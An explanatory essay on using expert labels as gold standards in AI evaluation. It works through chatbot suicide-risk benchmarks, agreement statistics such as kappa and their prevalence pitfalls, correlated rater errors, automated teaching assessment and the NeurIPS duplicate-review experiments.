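# When the Gold Standard Is Itself a Proxy: Expert Judgment as Ground Truth in AI Evaluation

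## What a gold standard is and what it stands in for

In AI evaluation, a gold standard is the set of verdicts that evaluators treat as correct when they score a system. Evaluators score a model that reads mammograms by how well it matches radiologists' diagnoses, and they can score a chatbot's safety by whether clinicians approve of its replies. "Ground truth" is another common name for these verdicts. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) notes that the phrase generally means information that objective evidence has shown to be true, but in AI it means the data developers use to train and check an algorithm. When experts label that data, the labels record what the experts thought.

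The *target* of an evaluation is the fact or quality evaluators want to determine, such as whether a patient has cancer or whether a reply would harm its reader. The *reference standard* is the best method they have for determining it. A *gold label* is the result of applying that method to one item, such as a mammogram or a reply.

### From a distressed user to a safety score

Suppose a person who is thinking about suicide hints to a chatbot that they cannot go on, and the chatbot replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at roughly 1.2 million people a week. The target is whether the reply would harm this person. To know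 that, one would have to know what the person did next and what they would have done after a different reply, which nobody can observe.

Clinicians who rate the reply have only a transcript. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes what the transcript leaves out. A clinician in a consulting room draws on body language, posture and a long history with the patient. The consequences of a reply may take months or years to appear, and the same words may help one user and hurt another. The transcript may also omit earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) notes that a request that looks harmless by itself can mean something very different when an earlier conversation showed signs of distress. A rater who has only the later conversation may therefore misunderstand the user's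 situation.

The clinician then turns the transcript into a rating. Bentley and colleagues, who work at the mental health company Spring Health, tested a benchmark called VERA-MH, in which language models play the distressed users. Six licensed clinicians at the company used a rubric, or scoring guide, to rate the conversations under five headings: whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, kept the conversation supportive and respected the limits of an AI. The worst rating under each heading is "High Potential for Harm", which a chatbot gets, for example, if it gives no crisis resources when the user needs them. The benchmark's developers had drawn up a list of dangerous features from research, suicide prevention guidelines and outside advice, and the clinicians judged whether a reply had those features rather than whether it would harm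 a particular person. There are no universal rules yet for how a chatbot must respond to a user at risk. Bentley and colleagues also acknowledge that a different answer to a single item on the form can move a rating from best to worst.

One opinion is rarely enough to set a gold label. *Adjudication* is the procedure that turns several opinions into one label, by vote, discussion or a senior decision. In the VERA-MH study, three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations under the five headings, producing 450 gold labels. The three were unanimous on 336 labels, and the majority outvoted one colleague on 113. All three differed on the remaining label, so the psychologist's rating was used. Anyone who later uses only the 450 labels cannot tell the unanimous ones from the contested ones. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of a test of medical answers, two physicians judged whether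 each answer met each criterion, and a further review resolved their disagreements.

The chain ends with the *judge model*, an AI model that grades replies in place of the clinicians. Bentley and colleagues gave four such models the same rubric, and each identified between 77.4% and 84.9% of the cases that the clinicians' consensus had put in the worst category. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), a judge model's ratings correlated more closely with an individual clinician's (0.49) than two clinicians' ratings did with each other (0.41). This is fair evidence that the model can fill out the rating form in a clinician's place, but comparing the model with clinicians cannot show whether the clinicians' ratings track harm.

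Every step in this chain is a proxy for the one before, and published figures usually come from the last step. OpenAI reported in 2025 that automated evaluations scored its new GPT-5 model as 91% compliant with the company's own written account of desired behaviour, against 77% for the previous version. The evaluations used more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, which OpenAI had picked for their difficulty. The scores are useful for comparing the two versions, but they do not measure the share of users whom the model would leave unharmed.

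A measurement's *reliability* is how far it gives the same result when other raters, or the same raters on another day, repeat it. Its *validity* is how far it captures the target and not something else. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too heavy every morning is reliable but not valid. The VERA-MH clinicians all came from one company, and Bentley and colleagues warn that shared procedures and a shared approach to risk may have inflated their agreement. Shared training makes raters more consistent whether or not the rule they learned is right, so high agreement is at best indirect evidence of validity.

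### "Best available" does not mean free of error

Medicine has the most careful vocabulary for these standards. Medical researchers evaluate a new test by comparing its results with those of a reference standard in the same patients. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) defines the clinical reference standard as "the best available method for establishing the presence or absence of the target condition" and reserves "gold standard" for a reference standard without error. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) expresses the same requirement as a sensitivity and a specificity of 100%.

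*Sensitivity* is the share of true positives that a test marks positive, and *specificity* the share of true negatives that it marks negative. *Prevalence* is the share of all items in which the condition is present. Take an invented batch of 1,000 replies, of which 100 would harm the user, and a judge model that flags the ones it rates as harmful:

| | Would harm | Would not harm |
|---|---|---|
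| Judge flags the reply | 80 | 45 |
| Judge passes the reply | 20 | 855 |

The prevalence is 10%, the sensitivity 80% (80 of 100) and the specificity 95% (855 of 900). The judge flags 125 replies, of which 80 are harmful, or nearly two in three. If prevalence falls to 1% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, only about one flagged reply in seven is harmful. OpenAI makes the same point about its own detection of distressed users, which it compares to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

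The table's columns sort replies by the truth, which no real study has direct access to. In practice evaluators sort them by gold label, so a "sensitivity of 80%" means that the judge flagged 80% of the replies that clinicians had marked as harmful. If the clinicians erred, the figure is off, and medical statisticians can calculate by how much only when they know something about the errors.

For this reason Mermel (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, argues that researchers who compare an AI system with anything less than a reference standard should report agreement with a comparative method instead of claiming accuracy, sensitivity or specificity. Under the definition Mermel quotes, what counts as a reference standard depends on "opinion and practice within the medical, laboratory, and regulatory community". Mermel's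 rule seems right for chatbot safety as well, where no such community has yet settled on a standard. Even an accepted standard may have alternatives, and Cohen and colleagues note that alternative reference standards for one condition do not always agree, sometimes because they pick up different stages of a disease. For example, a scan may confirm the disease in a patient who has had no clinical event.

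### Four kinds of reference standard

**Later outcomes.** A radiologist's opinion that a lump is malignant can be checked against a biopsy or the patient's later history. Most evaluations get no closer to the target than this, but outcomes are imperfect too. A needle biopsy can fail to collect any cells. Its result also depends on the training of the person who reads it under the microscope, so the outcome still includes some expert opinion. Doctors often order a biopsy only for patients whose scan looked suspicious and follow the others over time, so two groups in one study get different standards. Treatment between the test and the outcome can also make the comparison less clear. When the target is a reply's effect on a person, a good or bad outcome afterwards does not prove that the reply caused it.

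**Formal checks.** Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which software verifies every step. The research group Epoch AI built a benchmark on this in September 2026. In its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an AI system scores only if it proves or disproves one of 68 open problems and the Lean proof passes. Bugs in Lean itself are a remote worry. The greater risk is that the problem is mistranslated into Lean, because the software checks only the proof of the statement it is given. If a conjecture concerns whole numbers above one and the Lean version allows zero, a system could "disprove" it with a trivial case at zero, and every step would be correct. Epoch AI took 50 of its statements from an existing Google collection and had AI write the other 18. It says these 18 passed a first review but may still contain errors, and it is looking for more experts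 to read them. So someone still has to judge whether the formal statement is the intended one. The same holds for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Anyone can check the Lean version by machine, but to know what it settles, they must also know which statement it proves. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, it proves statements "C" and "D" of the official prize problem.

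**Answers fixed by construction.** Whoever builds a test item can set its correct answer in advance. The label then records what the builder intended, which the finished item may not match. In VERA-MH, simulated users followed profiles with a set level of suicide risk and a set style of disclosure, from guarded to open. When clinicians read the finished conversations, their ratings matched the scripted risk level only 71.6% of the time, and nearly all of the mismatches were ratings of lower risk than the script. For disclosure style, the match was 36.5%. Either the clinicians missed what was there, or the language models didn't follow their profiles. Bentley and colleagues treat the disclosure result as a weakness of the simulation, which is probably right, since most clinicians are unlikely to misread such a plain feature so often.

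**Expert opinion.** When there is no later outcome, formal check or script to score against, evaluators ask experts in the field. When several experts decide together whether each patient has a disease, medical researchers call it panel or consensus diagnosis. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed the radiology department of a large American hospital for 11 months as it tried out five AI tools. All five had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations in the hospital's own pilots. One tool estimated a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand, which physicians do by finding the closest picture in an atlas. Different hospitals use different atlases, radiologists disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings, and further tests can do little to settle who is right. Lebovitz and colleagues conclude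 that the labels recorded the experts' answers but not how experts deal with uncertainty in practice. Five tools in one hospital are a small sample, and accuracy commonly changes when a test moves to new patients, so the labels may not be the only cause, but managers still could not have predicted the poor results from the high scores.

### The criterion problem

Psychologists ran into this difficulty long before chatbots existed. They validate a test by comparing its scores with a *criterion*, a separate measure of the thing the test should predict. The criterion needs validating too, which they call the criterion problem. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) traces this problem through the American military's selection of air crews in the Second World War. The Army Air Force checked its aptitude tests against completion of flight training, and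 the tests predicted completion very well. It sent one group of 1,311 men into pilot training regardless of their scores. Every man in the lowest of nine score bands failed to finish, compared with 23.9% of those in the highest.

The Navy psychologist John Jenkins wanted to know whether tests designed to predict success in training also picked out good combat pilots. His team asked 2,872 experienced combat pilots in the Pacific to name two men they would gladly fly with and two they would not want on their wing. None of the tests predicted these nominations to any marked degree. This result calls for caution because men in combat had already passed selection and training, which narrows the spread of their scores and makes any correlation harder to find. The nominations were also opinions, so they were open to the same doubt as success in training as a criterion. However, the Army Air Force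 got the same result with other measures of combat performance, including photographs of bombing strikes. Jenkins concluded in his 1946 article "Validity for What?" that criteria are not "given of God" and that a good one can be as hard to build as the test.

If every criterion needs another criterion to validate it, the search never ends. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, borrowed the phrase "infinite frustration" for this problem. In one of their examples, a psychiatrist rates patients for "compulsive rigidity" so that researchers can check a new test of the trait. The psychiatrist decides that one easy-going man is rigid because the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl saw no reason to judge the test against such a rating, and regarded both as imperfect samples of the same trait.

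Their solution was to stop looking for a final criterion and ask how well a measure fits with everything else known about the subject. People first judged temperature by touch, which is unreliable, and early thermometers were useful only because they roughly agreed with it. People then found that observers agreed on the reading, that samples of one material melted at almost the same reading each time, and that gas pressure rose almost linearly with the mercury. After that, nobody used touch to correct a thermometer. A safety benchmark for distressed users could likewise stop depending on clinicians' judgment if it could be checked against similar regularities, especially in what happens to real users. Bentley and colleagues simulated all their users and write that they do not yet know whether their results carry over to real ones.

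## What agreement between experts shows and does not show

When evaluators cannot check expert labels against anything better, they usually report how well the experts agree with one another. Agreement measures reliability, and it may also indicate how often the labels are wrong, depending on why the experts make mistakes.

### Four measures of agreement

*Percent agreement* is the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement that happens by chance. Two people who label replies by tossing a coin will agree on about half of them.

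*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater used each label as often as they actually did, but without looking at the items. The numerator is how far observed agreement exceeds chance agreement, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded it. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. Kappa can also be negative, though *Measurement in Health and Disease* notes that only values between 0 and 1 have any useful meaning.

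Suppose two clinicians each label 100 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. They both label 45 replies safe and another 45 unsafe. They disagree on the other ten, with each clinician labeling five of them safe. Their observed agreement is 0.90. Each clinician used each label 50 times, so by chance they would both say "safe" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the replies and both say "unsafe" on another 0.25. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

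*Krippendorff's alpha* equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers can use it with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and they can treat a wide gap between two scores as a larger disagreement than a narrow one. For the 100 replies, alpha is also 0.80.

The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is used for numerical scores, such as ratings from one to five. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items, rather than from differences between raters or random error. If the ICC of a single rating is 0.30, then 70% of the variation comes from something other than the items. An average of several ratings has a higher ICC than a single rating because random errors partly cancel, so readers need to know which of the two a study reports. They also need to know whether the ICC treats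 consistent differences between raters as error, such as when one rater always scores a point lower than another. The statistician Joseph Fleiss showed that kappa is itself a form of intraclass correlation.

### The effect of prevalence

Suppose the same clinicians label a second batch of 100 replies. They both call 90 replies safe and again disagree on ten, with each clinician calling five of those ten safe. Each clinician said "safe" 95 times, so pₑ is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

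| | Both say safe | Both say unsafe | Disagree | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Second batch | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 |

Alpha gives nearly the same two values. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains that when chance agreement is high, correcting for it can turn high observed agreement into a low or even negative score on any measure built like kappa.

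The same effect appears in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* reanalyses a study in which two examiners gave yes-or-no ratings to 60 eyes. They agreed on 53 eyes (88%), but both answered "yes" for 52 of those, and kappa was only 0.18. The paper then rearranged the data so that the examiners agreed on 27 "yes" and 26 "no" ratings, which raised kappa to 0.77 while agreement stayed at 88%.

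Some statisticians regard this as a defect and prefer other measures. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa for pairs of equally accurate raters and finds that the problem becomes evident once prevalence passes 60%, while the alternative AC1 stays close to the observed agreement. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* finds that AC1 also stays close to the observed agreement when raters agree on only one of the two labels. AC1 is 0.89 for the second batch of replies, compared with 0.80 for the first. The higher score would mislead anyone evaluating safety, because the clinicians never agreed that a reply in the second batch was unsafe. A kappa near zero fairly describes how well they identified unsafe replies together.

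A low kappa doesn't prove that the raters are poor. Suppose two clinicians each mislabel 5% of replies, independently. They will agree on 90.5% of replies, however many are unsafe. If half the replies are unsafe, their kappa is 0.81. If 10% are unsafe it is 0.61, and if 1% are unsafe it is 0.14, although the clinicians are equally skilled each time. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* therefore warns that researchers cannot reliably compare kappas across studies. Publishing the whole table of counts is more useful, because readers can then see how often the raters agreed on the rare label.

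### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers often translate kappa into a word, usually with a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. They called values up to 0.2 slight, 0.2 to 0.4 fair, 0.4 to 0.6 moderate, 0.6 to 0.8 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, which uses the scale, notes that Landis and Koch described it as completely arbitrary.

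Other authors set different cut-offs. *Classification of distal radius fractures in children* compares three scales, and a kappa of 0.32 is "fair" on Landis and Koch's but "poor" on Svanholm's. Krippendorff's usual cut-offs for alpha, 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones, are also conventions. On Landis and Koch's scale, agreement between the two clinicians who mislabel 5% of replies would be "almost perfect", "substantial" or "slight", depending on how many unsafe replies the batch contained.

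*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* argues that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the ratings. A researcher who wants to know which of two chatbots is better on average can tolerate a lot of random label error by collecting more items. The same error rate could be unacceptable if a single label decides whether a person in crisis gets help. Kappa alone isn't enough to work out the error rate in either case.

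### From agreement to error rate

With some assumptions, agreement does imply an error rate. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a right answer and two raters each get it wrong at the same rate, *e*, independently of each other. They agree when both are right, which has probability (1 − *e*)², and when both are wrong, which has probability *e*². So:

agreement = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

If the raters agree on 74% of items, *e* is about 0.15, so each rater is right about 85% of the time. That is better than many people would guess.

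Taking a majority vote of three such raters improves the labels. The majority is wrong when two or all three raters err, so its error rate is 3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³, or about 6%. With five raters it is under 3%. This calculation is the main justification for panels.

The same assumptions also imply that contested labels are much less reliable than unanimous ones. If *e* is 15%, a unanimous label from three raters is wrong about once in 180 items. When the raters split two to one, the majority is right only 85% of the time, no better than one rater alone. About a quarter of the gold labels in the VERA-MH study were contested, although those ratings had more than two grades, so the 85% does not apply exactly. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), judges rated whether outputs such as mathematics problems were acceptable. In contested cases, human reviewers agreed with the majority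 73.8% of the time and with the dissenter 26.2% of the time. Under the simple model, this would mean that each judge errs about a quarter of the time, but more accurate judges facing unusually hard cases could produce the same result.

The assumption of one common error rate also matters, because raters can differ in skill and one rater may be better at recognising unsafe replies than safe ones. In *Multinomial tree models for assessing the status of the reference*, Botella, Huang and Suero (2013) count five unknowns for a test and an imperfect reference standard: the prevalence, and a sensitivity and a specificity for each of the two. A table of the two sets of verdicts provides only three independent numbers, so a single study cannot estimate all five. They solve this by combining at least three similar studies with different prevalences, assuming that sensitivity and specificity stay the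 same.

Even then, the data fit two opposite answers equally well. Botella and colleagues apply their method to four studies of the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test for dementia. The test has a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 87% in one solution, but 13% and 14% in the other, which would mean that both the test and the reference standard misclassify most patients. The formula for two equal raters has a similar pair of solutions, since an error rate of 85% also produces 74% agreement. Botella and colleagues choose the solution with the higher accuracy rates because researchers already knew that these instruments worked better than chance, which agreement between the instruments could not have shown.

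Disagreement between raters sets a minimum on their average error rate, even without these assumptions about error rates or independence. When two raters disagree on a yes-or-no question with a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average error rate must be at least half their rate of disagreement. If they disagree on 26% of items, they are wrong at least 13% of the time on average. High agreement does not show that the error rate is low, because two raters who always agree could both be wrong every time.

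### When experts make the same mistakes

Two raters' errors are independent if, given the true answer for an item, knowing that one rater got it wrong does not help predict whether the other did. Experts rarely meet this condition. They often learned from the same textbooks, they may work from the same rubric, and they read the same transcript, with the same facts missing. Even strangers with different training will make errors on the same items if some items are harder than others.

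Suppose 10% of replies mislead every rater, perhaps because the danger is clear only from an earlier conversation that nobody on the panel saw. On the remaining replies, each rater errs 5% of the time, independently. Each rater's overall error rate is then 14.5%, almost the same as before:

| | All errors independent | 10% of items mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each rater | 15% | 14.5% |
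| Agreement between two raters | 74.5% | 91.5% |
| Error rate of a majority of three | 6.1% | 10.7% |

The panel that agrees more produces worse gold labels. Someone who applied the formula for independent raters to the 91.5% agreement rate would infer that each rater errs on about 4.5% of items and that a majority of three errs on about 0.6%. The majority's actual error rate is about 18 times higher. Adding more raters would help little, because even a panel of a thousand would get the misleading 10% of items wrong.

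*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) gives an example. Annotators recorded how the datasets in machine-learning papers were made, including whether people or AI models wrote the annotations. Human reviewers then checked the records. When the researchers re-examined 100 records with the help of an AI model's output, they found that 26% were still wrong after this check. Many of the errors were human-written annotations recorded as model-generated, and automatic evaluation made similar mistakes. The sample is small, and the re-examination relied partly on a model that may have its own errors. But the example illustrates why a second reviewer, human or AI, may miss an error that comes from an easily overlooked detail.

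The argument that experts agree and the label is therefore right can be written out as follows:

1. The question has one right answer, and all the experts answered that question.
2. Each expert is right more often than wrong on items of this kind.
3. When experts make mistakes, they make them independently.
4. So two experts will seldom arrive at the same wrong answer.
5. These experts agree about this item, so their label is probably right.

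The claim that raters "seldom arrive at the same wrong answer" depends on their independence, which a high rate of agreement cannot establish. Raters may agree more because they make fewer mistakes or because they make the same ones. To tell which, someone has to compare at least some labels with evidence that is not subject to the raters' blind spots, such as later outcomes or information missing from the transcript. Discussion can make the problem worse, because a confident rater can talk the others into the same error, but it can also bring out a fact that only one of them noticed.

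The argument can also fail for rare labels, even when all three premises are true. Suppose two independent raters each err 15% of the time, and both call a reply unsafe. If half of all replies are unsafe, they are right about 97% of the time. If 10% are unsafe, they are right 78% of the time, and if 1% are unsafe, only about 24%. At 1%, most of the replies they both call unsafe are safe, because there are so many safe replies for both of them to get wrong. These difficulties arise whenever agreement is treated as accuracy, whether the raters are psychiatrists reading chatbot replies, eye specialists adjudicating images or committees reviewing the same papers.

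### Why a model can agree with an expert better than another expert does

Unreliable labels also limit how well anything can correlate with them. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of this effect, called *attenuation*, in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

The *correction for attenuation* estimates what the correlation between two measures would be without random error. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If expert labels have a reliability of 0.36, even a system that tracked the underlying quality perfectly could correlate with them at no more than √0.36 = 0.60.

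The formula explains why a model can agree with each expert far better than the experts agree with each other, a result that can look like superhuman performance. Each expert's rating can be treated as the sum of a score that the experts have in common and a random error peculiar to that expert. If two equally good experts correlate at 0.32, the common score accounts for 32% of the variation in either one's ratings. Their correlation is lowered by the error in both sets of ratings. A model that learned the common score exactly would add no error of its own, so it could correlate with either expert at up to √0.32, or about 0.57, without any information beyond the score they share.

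Such a model is easier to build than it sounds, because training on thousands of ratings by many people tends to average out their individual quirks. In the audit of mental health chatbots, two clinicians' scores correlated at 0.41, which implies that a model's scores could correlate with one clinician's at up to about 0.64. The judge model's correlation of 0.49 was well below that limit, so less noisy scoring could have produced it.

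However, the score that experts have in common includes their shared errors. If all the raters mistake a confident tone for good advice, a model trained on their labels will learn to reward confidence, and its correlation with the labels will go up. The correction for attenuation removes only random error, so it treats this shared mistake as part of the true score. The correction is also unstable when reliability is very low, because it divides by a small and uncertain number.

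### A test case in classroom teaching

*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) examined what happens when researchers judge AI models against labels from experts who agree poorly. The task was to rate the quality of classroom teaching. Trained and calibrated human raters had already scored a large set of mathematics lessons on 13 items from the MQI rubric and 12 from another. The MQI items included the quality of explanations and how well the teacher dealt with students' errors.

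Hardy compared these ratings with those of two kinds of language model. Five were encoders, which turn text into numbers rather than write replies. Hardy trained them on the human ratings, using fewer than 1,600 lesson transcripts, and tested them on lessons not used in training. The others were GPT models that an earlier study had prompted in three ways to rate four of the MQI items.

The human ratings were highly unreliable despite the training. Across the 13 MQI items, kappa between two humans ranged from 0.15 to 0.42, and their correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.47. Percent agreement made the ratings look much more reliable, ranging from 59% to 95%. The item on developing mathematical generalisations had the highest agreement, 95%, but the lowest kappa, 0.15. Raters agreed only 70% of the time on the item on linking mathematical ideas, yet its kappa was 0.31. The scores for generalisations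 were among the most lopsided in the data, so most of the 95% agreement came from raters giving the same common score.

Averaging over lessons improved reliability. Student explanations had the highest ICC of any item, at 0.30 for a single lesson and 0.72 for an average of six. For generalisations, averaging six lessons raised the ICC only from 0.04 to 0.19.

By the usual measures, the encoders did better than the human raters. On all 13 items, they had a higher correlation with a randomly chosen human than a second human did, and a higher weighted kappa, which treats larger score gaps as worse. They also had a higher ordinary kappa on nine items and higher exact agreement on seven. On the item about how much thinking the lesson's tasks demanded of students, the correlation between the encoders and a human was 0.52, close to the ceiling of 0.57, while the correlation between two humans was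 0.32. From these results alone, a researcher might have concluded that the models were ready to replace the human raters.

Hardy then estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from the teacher and would persist in another lesson or with another rater. For the human raters, this share was about 11% across all items, setting aside how harsh each rater was overall. For the encoders it was 10.6%, and they did better than the humans on eight of the 13 items.

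But two of the apparent successes did not hold up. On teachers' explanations, the encoders' scores had correlated with human scores at 0.44, compared with 0.28 between two humans, yet none of the variation in scores came from the teacher. The same happened with students' explanations. The reason is fairly clear. The transcripts did not show who was speaking, so the encoders had no direct way to tell a teacher's explanation from a student's. Hardy thinks they had probably picked up patterns of speech that go with good teaching in general.

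Hardy also compared a human's rating of one lesson with a model's rating of a different lesson by the same teacher, and corrected the correlation for attenuation. If a teacher's skill changes little from lesson to lesson, a human and a model that both detect it should still agree. They did on most items, but one exception was the use of multiple solution methods. Differences between teachers accounted for 37% of the variation in the encoders' ratings on this item, against 13% in the humans', yet the corrected correlation between the two was relatively low. Hardy infers that the encoders and the humans were interpreting the lessons differently. The encoders' greater reliability therefore leaves open whether they measured the right thing.

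The GPT models did badly, though this was not visible in a common statistic, the ICC. On teachers' explanations, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.03 with those of human raters. Yet when Hardy replaced a human's scores with a GPT model's and recalculated the ICC, it stayed at 0.17, the value for humans alone. Anyone who reported only the ICC could have taken the models for adequate substitutes. Hardy estimates that people would have produced less reliable ratings with the GPT ratings as an aid than without them. The encoders were more useful, and according to Hardy they could cut the cost of human raters by 80% on some items while also reducing bias.

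Hardy also found racial biases in both human and model ratings that were too consistent to be random error. These biases limit what the check across lessons can show. A teacher's race is the same in every lesson, so a bias shared by human raters and models would persist across lessons and look like agreement about teaching skill. Hardy acknowledges that the method offers only minimal evidence about accuracy and validity, and that establishing them would require a closer qualitative review of the lessons.

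Later work on automated teaching assessment has the same difficulty. A follow-up, *Measuring Teaching with LLMs* (2025), reports correlations above 0.65 with expert ratings, higher than the experts' average correlation with each other. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether language models can replicate human coding of lessons and tutoring. In *Validating automated assessments of teaching effectiveness*, machine scores were more accurate than human scores on 11 of 18 aspects of teaching, but accuracy was itself measured against a set of human ratings. The machine scores also did not consistently predict other outcomes.

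## Peer review as a repeated test of expert judgment

Most expert panels judge each item only once, so nobody learns whether a second panel would have agreed. Peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, is a rare exception. At least three reviewers normally score each paper from 1 to 10, the authors respond, and the reviewers discuss the paper. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, then recommends accepting or rejecting it. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers repeated this entire process with different people for about a tenth of the papers, which tested the consistency of the final decisions as well as the individual scores.

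### The two NeurIPS experiments

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) look back at the 2014 experiment they ran as the conference's programme chairs. They split the reviewers into two committees at random, but divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Both committees reached a decision on 166 papers, and they disagreed on 43.

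Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale when they chaired the 2021 programme. Each copy of a paper had its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair, who did not know that a second copy existed. The submitting authors knew, and responded to each set of reviews separately. The two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers.

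| | Both accept | Split | Both reject | Withdrawn | Total | Split as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 22 | 43 | 101 | – | 166 | 25.9% |
| 2021 | 99 | 203 | 462 | 118 | 882 | 23.0% |

Two committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate as the real ones, would have disagreed on 35.1% of the 2021 papers. The real committees avoided about a third of that disagreement, which is equivalent to a kappa of about 0.35. This slightly overstates their agreement, because it counts as agreements the 118 papers whose authors withdrew both copies after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the 764 papers that received two decisions.

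Authors could have distorted the result by putting more effort into defending one copy of their paper than the other. Some told the organisers that they would write a detailed response only for the copy with the higher scores, and in 50 cases the authors commented on that copy alone. But the conference eventually accepted only two of those 50 papers, while it accepted nearly every paper that had split the committees. Uneven effort can therefore explain very few of the 203 splits.

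On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions, and each was unanimous. The reviewers had discussed the papers with one another, so their unanimity is weaker evidence than it would be if they had judged independently.

### How 23% and one half can both be true

The experiments became known for a more alarming figure, that about half the accepted papers would change if NeurIPS reran its review process. The 2021 counts show how this is compatible with a disagreement rate of 23%. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, for a total of 401 acceptances. Both committees accepted the same 99 papers, which account for 198 of those acceptances (49.4%). The remaining 203 (50.6%) were for papers that one committee accepted and the other rejected.

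The same count works for any pair of committees. If *d* is the disagreement rate and *a* is the average acceptance rate, then:

share of acceptances upheld = 1 − *d*/(2*a*)

For 2021, the share of one committee's acceptances that the other upheld is 1 − 0.230/(2 × 0.227), or 0.49. This share counts only acceptances, while the disagreement rate covers all papers, most of which both committees rejected. Random committees would have upheld 22.7% of acceptances, so the real ones did about twice as well as chance.

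The share upheld in 2014 was almost the same, at 50.6%, but it is based on only 87 acceptances. Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range at roughly 38% to 64%.

Rejections look more stable than acceptances. In 2021, a second committee would have accepted only 14.9% of the papers that the first had rejected, if withdrawn papers count as rejections. However, committees choosing at random would have accepted only 22.7% of them, so much of this stability comes from the high rejection rate. When conference decisions are used as gold labels, the "reject" labels are fairly repeatable, but there was about an even chance that a second committee would have rejected any paper labeled "accept".

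### Why rare verdicts reproduce worst

NeurIPS picks a few accepted papers for talks, called orals and spotlights. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers and the other chose 25, with only three in common. If each committee had accepted only its own choices, the two would have disagreed on just 48 of 882 papers, or 5.4%, yet each would have rejected nearly nine in ten of the other's choices. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary.

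Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethics review. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, and again they had three in common. The committees agreed on whether to flag almost 96% of papers, but a paper flagged by one had only a 13% chance of being flagged by the other. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of fewer than one paper on average, so the flags were not purely random. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to uncertainty about which papers need a flag.

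Rarity alone makes a verdict harder to reproduce. The formula divides *d* by 2*a*, so the same small disagreement rate reverses a much larger share of choices when *a* is small. Suppose two committees give scores that follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.6, close to the 0.59 that Beygelzimer and colleagues measured. If each committee selects its top 25% of papers, the other will uphold about 54% of the choices. If each selects its top 2.5%, the other will uphold only about 25%, even though the committees' skill hasn't changed. This is because the top 2.5% of papers have extreme scores, which usually owe something to luck. The ethics flags were even less reproducible than this calculation predicts, which is consistent with reviewers also being unsure what they were looking for.

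### What the committees disagreed about

Many of the split papers were close calls. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might move up or down a grade. If these near misses count as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions differed. In 48% of the responses, the chairs said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. The responses covered only 99 of the 203 papers, and the chairs who replied may have been more diligent than those who didn't.

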